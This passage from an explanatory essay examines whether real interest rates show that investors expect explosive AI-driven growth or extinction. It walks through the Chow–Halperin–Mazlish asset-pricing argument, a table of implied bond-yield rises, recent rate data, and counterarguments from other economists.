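Such surveys are good evidence of what informed people believe, but nobody has a record of correctly predicting growth breaks. Opinions also change quickly. O'Neill and colleagues note that in 2020 the typical forecast on Metaculus, a prediction website, was that a "general AI system" would arrive in 2062. By April 2026, the typical forecast was 2032. The economists answered before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem or helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, though those results might have changed their views of AI more than their views of growth.

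### The interest-rate test

Investors reveal something about their expectations through the prices they accept. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that if investors expected AI to cause very rapid growth, real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation, would already be high. People who expect to be far richer in 20 years have little reason to save now and good reason to borrow. People who expect AI to kill everyone have no reason to save for later either. In both cases, borrowers would have to offer more to persuade anyone to lend. In simple form:

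Real interest rate = impatience + (θ × expected growth of consumption) + yearly risk of extinction

Here θ (theta) measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer. If impatience is 1 per cent, θ is 1 and there is no risk of extinction, the real interest rate is 3 per cent when expected growth is 2 per cent, and 16 per cent when expected growth is 15 per cent.

The test is much less sensitive when investors think fast growth is possible but not certain. A government bond pays the same amount whether growth is fast or slow, but the money matters far more to people if growth is slow and their incomes stay ordinary, so the slow-growth case largely determines the bond's price. The table shows how much the real yield on a 30-year bond would rise if θ is 1 and fast growth would make people so rich by the time the bond matures that the payment would hardly matter to them.

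| Chance of explosive growth or extinction within 30 years | Rise in 30-year real rate (points) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 |
| 25% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.3 |
| 75% | 4.6 |
| 90% | 7.7 |

When Chow and colleagues first published the argument in January 2023, real rates over 30 to 50 years were low, so they concluded that either such AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. Thirty-year inflation-protected American government bonds yielded about 1.5 per cent then and about 2.5 per cent by 2025. If the whole rise were due to AI, the table would imply a probability of about a quarter. But central banks had also raised rates to fight inflation, and governments were borrowing heavily.

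Short-term interest rates in late 2026 also give no sign that investors expect explosive growth. In November the Federal Reserve's main rate was between 3.75 and 4 per cent, and prices had risen by 3.7 per cent in the year to July, so the real rate was close to zero. But that rate mainly reflects the central bank's decisions, so it is a poor guide to what investors expect in 2050. Long-term rates are more relevant, but building data centres could also push them up, because it increases the demand for loans whether or not the investment pays off.

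The formula also simplifies what people want money for. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. Extra money would matter less and less if growth meant only more of today's goods, but if growth brought a treatment that added 20 healthy years of life, people might save hard to afford it, and interest rates could stay low.

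The effect on interest rates also depends on who expects to gain from advanced AI. A worker who thought wages would fall by 85 per cent, as in Korinek and Suh's model, would want to save more, which would push rates down. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, gets the opposite result by assuming that people who own more wealth when advanced AI arrives will control more of its labour. This gives people a reason to hold capital beyond the income it earns, so lenders demand higher interest to part with it. In the model, one-year rates rise to between 10 and 16 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent without this competition for AI labour. If Maresca's model is right, today's rates are stronger evidence against an early arrival than the original test suggests.

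Investors could also be wrong. Someone confident that explosive growth was coming could borrow at today's long-term rates, buy shares in chip makers and profit when other investors came to agree. But the bet might lose money for years first, and if the explosion came suddenly, everyone might already be rich or dead by the time it paid off, so the profit would be of little use. Few investors therefore have much reason to correct the market's mistake. Real rates of 2 or 3 per cent are good evidence that investors as a group are not confident of explosive growth within 30 years, but they are quite compatible with a one in ten chance of it.
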